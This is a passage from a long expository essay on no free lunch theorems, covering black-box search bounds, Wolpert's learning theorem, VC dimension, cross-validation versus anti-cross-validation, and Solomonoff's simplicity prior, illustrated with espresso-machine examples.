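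A local search that swaps two items whenever they are in the wrong order takes longer. Bierwirth, Doerr and Lengler (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Distance-Unbiased Sorting*, studied searches that can choose how far apart the two items should be but must then pick uniformly at random among all pairs at that distance. With one fixed distribution of distances, the best possible worst case is of order n(log n)² proposed swaps. Starting with long swaps and moving to shorter ones on a schedule set in advance saves a factor of order log log n. Bierwirth and colleagues prove that choosing each distance based on the current list and the whole history of the search doesn't improve the order further.

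In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had language models invent black-box algorithms and prove bounds on the evaluations they need. The proof checker Lean verified the bounds, and the system never ran the algorithms against each other. Across eight problem classes, 12 of 15 runs with frontier models ended in a verified bound. On a class called CycleUncover, the new algorithm needs order n² evaluations, while a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many. These results are compatible with the no free lunch theorems because each run began with a description of the class. The black-box model counts evaluations but not the computation between them. In nine of the twelve successful runs, the bound was polynomial (at most a fixed power of n) without relying on this uncounted computation.

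### Evaluations and computation

Counting only evaluations can leave out nearly all the work. In the *maximum clique* problem, the task is to find the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. A group's value is its size if its members all know each other, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can evaluate every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 evaluations for n people and reveals the whole network. It can then compute the largest clique without further evaluations, and use one last evaluation to submit it. For 100 people, this takes 4,951 evaluations, although there are about 10^30 possible groups.

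The calculation before the last evaluation may take exponential time. Maximum clique is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Droste and colleagues therefore considered allowing only polynomial time between evaluations, but found that an algorithm could still reconstruct an easier problem from the values it receives and solve it with a specialised method. They also proposed limiting the algorithm's memory to a few points, as in most local searches.

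The gap between evaluations and computation is very general. In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), each feasible solution is a subset of n items with unknown weights, and the black box reveals only which of two solutions has the better total weight. About n² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find the best solution no matter which subsets are feasible, but the running time can still be exponential.

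Continuous optimization has the same distinction. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes how his research moved from reaching the limits of the black-box model to using the visible structure of problems.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Work on *3-SAT* produced a result about visible structure in October 2026. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero.

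AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. The exponent in its running time grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and the proof has a Lean version.

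*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and P versus NP remains open. The refuted hypothesis had implied that maximum clique takes exponential time. That may still be true, but proving it would need a different argument.

The new algorithms are also useless at any practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm using the grid method it analyses would give an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational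 Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method in practical solvers that also works by reading the formula.

None of this changes the bound for a hidden optimum. Suppose a formula has 100 clauses, and each fixes a different variable by repeating the same alternative three times. Anyone who can read the formula can write down the solution in 100 steps. If a black box returns only whether an assignment satisfies the whole formula, the searcher faces a hidden optimum among 2^100 strings and needs about 6 × 10^29 evaluations. This bound doesn't depend on any unproven hypothesis about computation, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm can't lower it. *The program is still there* (2026) proves another bound of this kind for algorithms that receive only scores, also without assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

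If the box instead returns the number of clauses an assignment satisfies, the same formula becomes OneMax. For any 3-SAT formula, this number is a sum of terms that each involve at most three variables, so evaluating every assignment with at most three true variables is enough to calculate it for all the others. With 100 variables, that takes 166,751 evaluations. The rest of the search is computation, which is the only part a faster 3-SAT algorithm could shorten.

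## The theorem for learning from examples

A search algorithm chooses which points to evaluate and tries to find a good one. In *supervised learning*, a program instead receives examples, each an input with its correct label, and has to predict the labels of other inputs. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. In the espresso example, the previous owner might leave a list of settings marked "good" or "bad", and the new owner would have to predict whether other settings make good coffee.

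The labels come from a *target function* f, which corresponds to the objective function in search. A *learner* is any rule that turns a list of examples into a prediction for every input. Its *off-training-set error* is the fraction of inputs outside its examples for which its prediction is wrong. This measure excludes the examples, much as repeats are ignored in search, because a learner could get them right just by memorising them.

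Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner has the same error on inputs outside the training set when that error is averaged over all target functions. With k possible labels, this average is 1 − 1/k, the same as random guessing. The result holds for *zero-one loss*, which counts each prediction as right or wrong.

### Counting the functions that remain

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short counting argument. With n inputs and k labels, there are k^n possible target functions. Once the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, the target can still take any value at the other n − m, so k^(n−m) functions remain. For any unseen input and any label, exactly k^(n−m−1) of the remaining functions give the input that label. Any prediction the learner makes for that input is therefore correct for a fraction 1/k of the remaining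 functions and wrong for the rest. Since this is true for every unseen input and every list of examples, it is also true on average.

A coffee machine might have a dial with four positions, a, b, c and d, each of which makes good coffee (1) or bad coffee (0). The examples cover a, b and c, and the learner predicts d, so n = 4, k = 2 and m = 3. If the examples are 1, 1, 0, then 2^(4−3) = 2 of the 16 possible machines remain, 1100 and 1101. Either prediction for d is right for one of these machines and wrong for the other. There are eight possible lists of examples, and a learner makes one of two predictions for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 deterministic learners. Each is right on exactly 8 of the 16 machines.

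One of these learners, the copying learner, predicts that d will be the same as c. Another, the reversing learner, predicts that d will differ from c. On five of the machines (0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111), turning the dial never makes the coffee worse. The copying learner is right on four of these and the reversing learner on one. On the other eleven machines, the copying learner is right on four and the reversing learner on seven.

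When there are several unseen inputs, all learners have the same distribution of scores across the possible target functions, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example with eight kinds of oatmeal, six of which the learner has tasted. Four target functions are consistent with those six. Every learner gets both untasted kinds right on one of these functions, exactly one right on two, and neither right on the last.

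The theorem also covers noisy labels, such as a setting that makes good coffee 70% of the time, and allows any distribution over the inputs. It does not cover every way of scoring predictions. Wolpert (1995) found that some learners are better than others under *quadratic loss*, which squares the difference between the prediction and the true value. If the labels are 0 and 1, a learner that ignores the examples and always predicts 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 on every unseen input, while one that predicts only 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2. Wolpert also showed that, even under quadratic loss, any learner has the same average loss as a randomised version of itself.

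### Choosing the method that did worst

The standard way to choose between learning methods is *cross-validation*, which sets aside part of the data, trains each method on the rest and compares their errors on the part set aside. This is usually repeated with different parts set aside, and the method with the lowest total error is chosen. *Anti-cross-validation* follows the same procedure but chooses the method with the highest total error.

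Wolpert imagines two scientists who choose from the same fixed list of favourite methods, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Because the list is fixed, each scientist is a learner, following a rule that turns a set of examples into predictions. By the theorem, they therefore tie.

On the four-position dial, suppose the two candidate methods are "predict good everywhere" and "predict bad everywhere". Neither needs training, so all three examples are available for testing. Given the examples 1, 1, 0, cross-validation picks the first method and predicts good coffee at d, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and predicts bad coffee. Each is right on one of the two machines that fit the examples, and on eight of all 16 machines.

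Wolpert admits that it is hard to produce target functions on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He describes testing on held-out data as a formalisation of the scientific method, in which theories are judged by how well they predict later experiments. The learning version of the inner-product formula implies that a preference for held-out testing must correspond to a belief that some target functions are more probable than others. Researchers openly argue about other such beliefs, for example that targets are smooth or that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Ranking learning programs by their scores on hidden test sets depends on the belief behind held-out testing, but according to Wolpert, nobody debates that belief or has written it down as a formal assumption about how P(f) relates to the methods being compared.

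Wolpert made the same point about fitting the examples in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*. No one can show from first principles that a function that fits the examples well will also do well on other inputs. Anyone who trains a neural network to fit data therefore relies on an assumption about the physical world.

### A task that defeats each learner

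Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how much a learner can infer from a sample, has a different result with the same name. For every learner, there is some task on which it fails, and this conclusion involves no averaging over target functions. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives an exact version, which applies to any set of 2m inputs, where m is more than 2, and any learner that receives m examples. For some target function with labels 0 and 1 and some distribution over the inputs, the learner's error is at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10. The error is the probability of a wrong prediction on another input drawn from the same distribution, which may be one the learner has already seen.

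The proof uses the averaging argument. Suppose every input is equally likely and the target function is chosen at random from all possible functions. The m examples cover at most half the inputs, so a new input is unseen with probability at least 1/2. The learner is wrong half the time on unseen inputs, so its average error is at least 1/4, and at least one target function must give it an expected error that high. On that function, let p be the probability that the error is at least 1/10. Since the expected error is at least 1/4 and at most p + (1 − p)/10, p must be at least 1/6, which is more than the theorem requires.

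The task is solvable, since a learner that always outputs that target function has no error on it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise the result as saying that no learner that uses only data is universal. This is weaker than Wolpert's theorem, because it allows some learners to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite work by Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. For every learner in that setting, another succeeds in all the same cases and some further ones, so there is no best learner.

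The error can also be much closer to 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. If there are far more possible inputs than examples, the learner has seen almost none of them. Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf's survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that for any learner and any fixed number of examples, there is a distribution with perfectly predictable labels on which the learner's expected error is as close to 1/2 as one likes.

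The nearest-neighbour method predicts an input's label by a vote among the most similar examples. As the number of examples grows, a suitable version of it approaches the lowest possible error on every distribution. This is consistent with the theorem because the number of examples needed to get close to that error depends on the distribution, and no number is enough for all distributions. A user who doesn't know the distribution therefore can't tell how many examples will be enough.

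### Finite VC dimension

Learning theory avoids the worst case by comparing the learner only with a chosen set of classifiers, which are functions that assign a label to every input. This set is called a *hypothesis class* or *model*. It can be infinite, but it must be limited in how many ways it can label a set of inputs. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a classifier for every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

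One example is the class of classifiers that predict bad coffee below some threshold on a smooth dial and good coffee above it. These can label any single setting either way. But given two settings, no threshold makes the lower one good and the higher one bad, so the VC dimension is 1. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label twenty settings in only 21 of the 2^20 (about a million) possible ways. The class of all functions on the dial can label any number of settings in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

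If a class shatters 2m inputs, Hazan's proof works using only those inputs, so a learner with m examples will fail on some target function from the class. If the VC dimension is infinite, this happens however many examples the learner receives. If it is finite, some number of examples is enough to get close to the best classifier in the class, whatever the distribution. Textbooks call these two results together the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the no free lunch theorem as a consequence of this theorem, since the class of all hypotheses has infinite VC dimension.

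A learner can also use a series of increasingly large classes and penalise the larger ones, a method called *structural risk minimisation*. This avoids committing to one small class, but the guarantee depends on which class contains the best classifier, and the user doesn't know that in advance.

Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to restrict the distribution of inputs. The worst-case proof spreads the inputs evenly over the whole domain. Photographs are not spread this way, because most possible grids of pixels look like static, which a camera almost never produces. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) measures how concentrated the inputs are by their Rényi entropy. If the entropy is known to be low, the original theorem no longer applies, because it needs the uniform distribution. A number of examples roughly equal to the exponential of the entropy is then sufficient, and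 this can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. The paper also proves a new no free lunch theorem for this case.

Researchers have also used the worst-case theorem to prove limits on language models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) extends the theorem to any number of labels and proves a stronger bound when there are three or more. With k labels, a random guess at an unseen input's label is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k, so the lower bound on the average error in Hazan's proof rises from 1/4 to (1 − 1/k)/2.

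### Guarantees that hold for every target

The simplest way to use a hypothesis class is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, for a finite class F and N independent examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most

√(ln |F| / 2N)

With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The bound holds for every target function and every distribution over inputs. The same argument in reverse shows that *anti-empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the classifier with the most mistakes on the examples, has an expected error within 2.6 points of that of the worst classifier in F.

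So one method ends up near the best classifier and the other near the worst, whatever the target function, yet by Wolpert's theorem both have the same average error. A common explanation is that the guarantee counts errors on inputs the learner has already seen, while Wolpert's theorem does not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this difference is often far too small to matter. If each input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion possible inputs. If all are equally likely, a million examples cover at most about a millionth of them, and the two expected errors differ by at most about a millionth.

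Their explanation is that on a typical target function, the best and worst classifiers in F are almost equally bad. Nearly all functions on a trillion inputs look like coin tosses. If we choose a million classifiers without knowing such a function, the best will be wrong on more than 49.999% of the inputs and the worst on less than 50.001%, so a classifier close to the best is almost no better than guessing. The anti-method can still beat the ordinary method on particular functions, but when the bound is tight, this happens only if no classifier in F is much better or worse than guessing.

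### What the guarantees condition on

Wolpert's deeper objection is that such guarantees take the target function as given and average over the data sets it might produce, while a practitioner has one known data set and an unknown target function. He calls conditioning on the target function "backwards", and notes that Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians have long argued about this. In his 1996 paper, he showed that a low error on a large training set and a small VC dimension are not enough to conclude that the off-training-set error is probably low.

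A coffee machine with a million settings shows why. Suppose the class contains only one classifier, which predicts good coffee at every setting, so its VC dimension is zero. The owner tries twenty settings at random, and all of them make good coffee. If the classifier were wrong at more than a quarter of the settings, the chance of getting twenty good coffees would be less than 0.4%. It does not follow that the classifier is right at three quarters of the settings or more with a probability of at least 99.6%.

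Under a uniform prior, that conclusion is wrong. Almost every machine makes good coffee at about half its settings, so twenty good cups in a row are a one-in-a-million fluke, and the untried settings are still as likely to be bad as good. The guarantee still holds, because a misleading sample is rare on every machine, but under this prior practically every sample of twenty good cups is misleading.

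Wolpert is right that drawing a conclusion about a particular data set from the guarantee requires a prior, but a very weak one is enough in this example. If the owner assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a machine that makes good coffee everywhere, and spreads the rest evenly over all machines, then twenty good cups raise that probability to 99.9%.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply to Wolpert by questioning what should count as a learning algorithm. In the no free lunch theorems, a learner is a function of the data alone. Many standard methods also need a model as input, such as the class F in empirical risk minimisation or the prior in a Bayesian method. Once the user has supplied a model, the method becomes a function of the data alone and must fail on some tasks, but it may succeed on some of those tasks with a different model.

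Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a method of this kind can sensibly be judged only by how well it uses the model it receives, not by whether it works in general. This standard justifies the usual methods but not their opposites. Someone with reason to believe that F contains a good classifier also has reason to believe that empirical risk minimisation will find one nearly as good. The anti-method would still tend toward the worst classifier in F. They know of no condition under which anyone has proved the anti-method better with the same class, and think it very unlikely that one exists.

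The same applies to cross-validation. In the simplest version, M methods are trained on half of N examples, and the one with the lowest error on the other half is chosen. Its expected error is at most √(ln M / N) above that of the best method. With 100 methods and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 2.1 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method with the highest error on the second half, comes within the same margin of the worst method.

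This result partly supplies the assumption that Wolpert says is missing. When repeats are rare, cross-validation beats anti-cross-validation on average by roughly the gap between the best and worst methods on the list. It therefore does better under any P(f) that makes this gap larger, on average, than the small error terms in the bounds. The uniform prior doesn't meet this condition, because under it all the methods are about as good as guessing. The condition relates P(f) to the list of methods, as Wolpert asks, but it concerns an average over data sets, so it doesn't settle what to conclude from any one data set.

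The guarantees also assume that the examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this assumption as a further bias, built into the way the problem is set up. A filter trained on last year's spam has no such guarantee once spammers change their methods.

The reply leaves open which model to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps round after 18 like the hours on a clock. The three examples are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit them, but the first predicts f(0) = 0 and the second predicts f(0) = 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members. Most people would say that the second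 class looks tailored to the data, and Ebtekar and colleagues did construct it that way. But someone could have chosen it before seeing any data, and it would then have had the same guarantee as the straight lines.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, and that this leads back to Hume's problem of induction, but they deny that the theorems make that problem worse. Their reply fits deep learning less well than older methods. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so choosing one hardly restricts the model. Much of the bias comes instead from the training procedure, which tends to settle on solutions that are simple in some sense, so the method and the model are no longer clearly separate.

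## Whether a structured world makes the theorems irrelevant

Many researchers accept the theorems as mathematics but think that practitioners can ignore them, because real problems have structure. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All algorithms tie only if any two functions that differ by a relabelling of the points are equally probable.
2. Real problems don't meet this condition.
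3. The theorems therefore have no bearing on real problems.

The first premise is the tie condition that Igel and Toussaint proved for search. The second is a well-supported claim about the world. Together they imply only that some algorithm beats another on real problems by some performance measure, and the conclusion goes further than that. A buyer who learns that the espresso machines on sale violate the condition still doesn't know whether to start at a or at c.

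### Why real problems break the condition

In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears defended learning against the conservation law that Schaffer had proved. They replaced Schaffer's sum over all targets with *expected generalization performance*, which weights each target by its probability. This quantity is conserved only if the world has certain symmetries, and they saw no reason to assume in advance that it does. That seems a fair way to place the burden of proof, but without the symmetries a learner may do either better or worse than guessing.

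Webb (1996) points out in *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance* that people construct tasks for learning programs and choose inputs that they think are related to the labels in a way the program can capture. Few researchers would worry if their program failed to predict the output of a random number generator. Nor would they mind if C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, failed on a task in which each label was the number of missing entries in a record, since its trees can't test whether an entry is missing. A knowledgeable user wouldn't try either task. This selection could make the tasks people attempt favourable even if most conceivable tasks were hopeless, but it works only because people already know something about the task and the program.

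### Functions too large to write down

A more general argument starts from the length of a function's description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in a chosen universal programming language. A function's table of values is a string of bits, and English's *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* uses a standard counting result to show that hardly any such string has a description much shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of all n-bit strings can be compressed by more than k bits.

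In English's example, inputs and values are both 32-bit numbers, so a table listing a function's value for every input takes 2^37 bits, or about 17 gigabytes. Fewer than one in 2^134,217,728 of these tables can be compressed by more than 0.1%.

English thought the ties between algorithms were better supported because the values of almost every individual function look like coin tosses, as they do when averaging over all functions. Good values are common and evenly spread in such functions, and no strategy beats visiting many points quickly. For a function on 2^32 points, about 99.995% of the orders in which a program could visit them reach one of the best hundred-thousandth of values within the first million points. A program can't learn on these functions, because the values already seen carry no information about the rest.

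The same count also gives critics their best argument, because almost all the functions in the average are ones nobody could ever encounter. A table with one bit for each of 2^100 points would fill about eight quadrillion 20-terabyte drives, roughly a million for every person alive. Any function on this space that a computer evaluates must therefore come from a program much shorter than its table. Programs that fit in a terabyte can compute at most about 2^(8×10^12) of the 2^(2^100) functions from these points to 0 and 1, so a uniform prior can't be right for computed problems of this size.

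The argument depends on the size of the search space. Each of the 10^1000 large espresso machines has a table that fits in 416 bytes, so storage limits don't rule out any of them.

Algorithms can still tie when the uniform prior is ruled out. They all perform equally well on average over the needle-in-a-haystack functions, which have the same value at every point but one. A computer could store any of these functions, even on 2^100 points. English points out that they are the simplest non-constant functions and also the hardest to optimise.

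Such cases are very special, though. Every relabelling of a function on 2^100 points can fit in a terabyte only if the function takes a single value at all but about 120 billion points. If that value is good enough, any search succeeds almost at once. Otherwise, finding one of the exceptions takes about 10^19 evaluations on average, or three centuries at a billion a second. The second premise looks secure for large computed problems that are neither this easy nor this hard.

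### Structure that nobody has identified

Wolpert and Macready argue that the theorems still matter in a structured world, though they don't defend the uniform prior as a description of that world. They say the existence of structure doesn't justify choosing any particular algorithm, because someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm.

Suppose three factories make the small espresso machine. Machines from the first make good coffee only at position a, those from the second only at b, and those from the third only at c. Each factory is perfectly consistent, and its output taken alone violates the tie condition as much as possible. But a buyer who doesn't know which factory made the machine, and has no reason to think one more likely than another, still can't justify starting at one position rather than another.

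Wolpert and Macready also say that if practitioners know about a problem's structure but don't use it in their algorithm, P(f) is "effectively uniform". This is misleading as a statement about performance, because an algorithm's results depend on the actual machines, not on what the buyer knows. An algorithm that starts at a will do very well on machines from the first factory, even if its designer chose a by accident and had no justification for the choice. They allow for this elsewhere in the paper, where they attribute such success to a "fortuitous" match between algorithm and problem.

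Tom English quantifies the need for built-in knowledge. If a program evaluates a function at every point, the complexity of its record of values differs from that of the function's table by at most roughly the program's length. A one-megabyte optimizer can therefore account for at most about 0.006% of a typical 17-gigabyte table. To do much better than chance on such a function, a program would have to contain a large part of it. A short program can closely match only functions that have structure.

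The knowledge needn't be detailed enough to write down P(f). An owner who knows that the coffee never gets worse as the dial turns one way, but not which way, can beat a plain sweep in either direction. Someone who knows only that neighbouring settings usually make similar coffee has a reason to move well away from a setting that makes a terrible cup.

### Averaging over priors

Wolpert and Macready support their reply with a second theorem, which shows that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible prior, as they do when averaged over every possible function. They conclude that the uniform prior is "typical", not a pathological exception.

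Wolpert gives the proof. If there are N functions, a prior π is a list of N probabilities that add up to 1. Let S_A(f) be algorithm A's average score on f, so that its average score under π is Σ_f π(f) S_A(f). Now average this over all priors, giving every prior equal weight. The scores S_A(f) don't depend on π, so only the probabilities need averaging:

average over π of Σ_f π(f) S_A(f) = Σ_f S_A(f) × (average of π(f))

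The set of all priors is symmetric across functions, so π(f) has the same average for every f. These N averages add up to 1, so each is 1/N. The right-hand side is therefore A's average score under the uniform prior, under which all algorithms tie. An algorithm that does better than another over one set of priors must therefore do correspondingly worse over the rest.

The proof also shows why the theorem adds little to the argument. Drawing a prior at random and then drawing a function from it gives every function probability 1/N, just as a uniform prior does. Anyone who rejects the uniform prior over functions has the same reason to reject equal weights over priors.

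The two assumptions give different predictions only when several problems share a prior. If one small machine turns out to be 100, the next machine from the same source is also 100 with probability 2/9 instead of 1/8. The other seven possibilities remain equally likely, so the buyer learns nothing about machines that are merely similar. With 10^1000 possible machines, even an exact repeat has negligible probability.

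An average also doesn't have to be typical of what it averages. If the three factories are equally likely, their average is a uniform prior over 100, 010 and 001, but no factory makes machines in those proportions.

### Probability zero and "typical"

Igel and Toussaint found that a randomly chosen prior satisfies the tie condition with probability zero. Both this result and Wolpert and Macready's are correct, although they seem to contradict each other. On the small machine, a tie requires 001, 010 and 100 to be equally probable, and 011, 101 and 110 to be equally probable. A random prior has no more chance of meeting these conditions than a random point in a room has of lying on a given line. Almost every prior therefore favours some algorithm over another, but different priors favour different algorithms, and the advantages cancel across priors.

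On the small machine, for example, the adaptive algorithm misses the good cup within two evaluations on 010, and the fixed algorithm misses it on 100. The adaptive algorithm is therefore better whenever the prior makes 100 more probable than 010, and worse whenever it makes 100 less probable. Each case covers half of all priors.

Wolpert and Macready's word "typical" is also partly justified, because one algorithm's lead over another is usually small. For scores between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square lead under a randomly drawn prior is at most 1/√(N + 1). It is about 17 percentage points for the two algorithms on the small machine, where N is 8. On the large machine it is at most about 10^−500, so two algorithms are effectively tied under nearly every randomly drawn prior.

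But a randomly drawn prior on a large space spreads nearly all its weight over incompressible functions, as the uniform prior does, so the storage argument counts equally against both priors. Neither "probability zero" nor "typical" is therefore evidence about the P(f) that people face.

### Almost no free lunch

The storage argument is much less effective against a weaker theorem about functions simple enough to store. In *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001) prove that for each function a heuristic optimises efficiently, there are many related functions on which the same heuristic does badly. They call this the *almost no free lunch theorem*.

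Jansen's lecture slides *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I* (2012) give the exact statement, which concerns functions that assign each string of n bits an integer from 0 to N. For any black-box algorithm, randomised or not, there are at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) such functions on which it has a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n/3) of failing to find the optimum within 2^(n/3) evaluations.

The proof places the optimum in a region that A almost never visits. Suppose A runs for 2^33 evaluations, about 8.6 billion, on a function f of 99-bit strings. Grouping the strings by their first 66 bits gives 2^66 blocks of 2^33 strings each. A can enter at most 2^33 blocks, so its probabilities of entering each block add up to at most 2^33. At least one block must therefore have a probability of at most 2^33/2^66, or about one in 8.6 billion.

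Suppose we change f only inside that block, giving one string the new top value and the others any lower values. Until A enters the block, it receives the same values as it would from f, so it makes the same choices and almost certainly never finds the new optimum. Each of the other 2^33 − 1 strings in the block can take any of N values, which gives the number in the theorem.

Most of these functions are as incompressible inside the block as any random table. But one can also change the value of just one string, s. The program for the new function is then the old program plus the instruction "if the string is s, return N", which adds about 99 bits to specify s. There are 2^33 such functions in the block alone. Jansen's statement also covers evaluation time and circuit size, which likewise grow by at most a fixed multiple of n.

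If f is OneMax, each of these single changes produces a trap. A climber that flips one bit at a time solves OneMax in at most 100 evaluations, but has practically no chance of finding the hidden string in billions of evaluations. An algorithm that does well on a simple function may therefore do badly on others that are nearly as simple, and showing this doesn't require averaging over functions or assuming a prior. According to Droste and colleagues, a heuristic succeeds only on functions whose values lead it toward good solutions.

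The theorem is in one respect weaker than a result that all algorithms tie, because each trap is built for a particular algorithm, and another algorithm may happen to try the hidden string early. It also counts only finding the exact optimum as success. On the altered OneMax, where the hidden string is worth 100, the climber still reaches 99 and so finds the second-best of 2^99 strings. For someone who just wants a good solution, that is almost as good as the optimum. The trap matters if the hidden value is far higher than the rest, and how often that happens in real problems depends on P(f).

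### When the inputs are uneven

Learning has its own version of the irrelevance argument, because the standard worst-case theorem relies on equally likely inputs and real inputs are uneven. The new theorem in *Overfitting has a limitation* shows how much survives when the inputs have low Rényi entropy. For a distribution Q, this entropy is

H_α(Q) = ln(Σ_z Q(z)^α) / (1 − α)

where α is a chosen number, here from 0 up to but not including 1. Near 1, the formula approaches the ordinary entropy of information theory. The exponential of H_α works as an effective number of inputs. For M equally likely inputs it is exactly M, whatever α is, and it is smaller if some inputs are more common than others.

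For any number n₀ and any learner with at most n₀ examples, the theorem guarantees that there is a target function and a distribution with an effective number of inputs no greater than 2n₀ on which the learner does badly. With two labels, its expected error is at least 1/4, and its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof picks 2n₀ inputs, makes them equally likely and applies the old theorem to them. If a user knows only that the effective number of inputs is at most a million, no learner with half a million examples or fewer can guarantee a low error.

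The amount of data that the paper proves sufficient is far larger than this. With a million effective inputs, its formula gives about 235 billion examples to keep the gap between training error and true error below ten percentage points. The amount actually needed can be much closer to the lower limit. If the million inputs are equally likely and their labels are fixed, a learner that only memorises will have seen about 90% of them after 2.3 million examples.

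In that example, the target function is still arbitrary, so uneven inputs help the learner because the same inputs recur, not because it can infer the labels of new ones. Wolpert's learning theorem allows any distribution over inputs, so low entropy in that distribution doesn't improve the average off-training-set error. Predicting the labels of new inputs requires structure in the target function as well.

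Users also cannot normally check that the entropy is low enough, so in practice they have to assume it is. By the paper's own account, a reliable estimate would take far more data than there are possible inputs, which is at least as much as learning would need.

### What each side can keep

Critics can still rely on both of their premises for large computed problems. An engineer who compares two optimizers for bridge design has no reason to expect them to perform equally well. The better one must do worse on other problems, but this is no objection to it if those problems are tables too large to exist. The almost no free lunch theorem is a more serious warning, because the problems that defeat an optimizer in that theorem are simple enough for someone to encounter.

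Wolpert and Macready's objection to the conclusion still stands. The fact that the world is structured doesn't favour hill climbing over hill descending, because a defender of either method can cite it. To prefer one, a person has to make some claim about what the structure is like.

The open question is how weak that claim can be. Knowledge of bridges or coffee machines is clearly enough in some cases, but it would justify only methods for those problems. A general-purpose method needs an assumption that covers many fields, and the best-known candidate is that functions with short descriptions are more probable than those with long ones.

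## Simplicity priors and universal induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short descriptions, which many people know as Occam's razor, into a prior over problems. It gives each function f a probability proportional to

2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f in bits. Someone who wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit would produce the shortest program for f with probability 2^(−K(f)). (Each program has to mark its own end, which keeps the total of these weights at or below 1.)

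The table of a typical large espresso machine takes about 3,322 bits. If 100 bits are enough to describe another machine, this prior makes it about 10^970 times as probable as the typical one.

Algorithms no longer perform equally well on average under this prior, because functions with the same histogram can have different probabilities. For example, a function with good marks at the first 500 settings has a much shorter description than one with the same marks scattered at random. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) is about this case. Most of the traps in the last section take about 99 more bits to describe than OneMax, so each of these is about 2^99 times less probable under this prior.

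### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff applied the idea to predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. Let x be the bits so far. Their weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add bits to a shorter one. The predictor gives the next bit a probability of M(x1)/M(x) of being a 1.

If an owner tries the settings of a long dial in order and the first twenty cups are good, the next cup is still as likely to be bad as good under the uniform prior. Solomonoff's predictor favours another good cup because it gives more weight to shorter programs. With 1 for a good cup and 0 for a bad one, a program that prints 1s for ever is shorter than one that prints twenty 1s and then a 0, because the second program has to contain the number 20.

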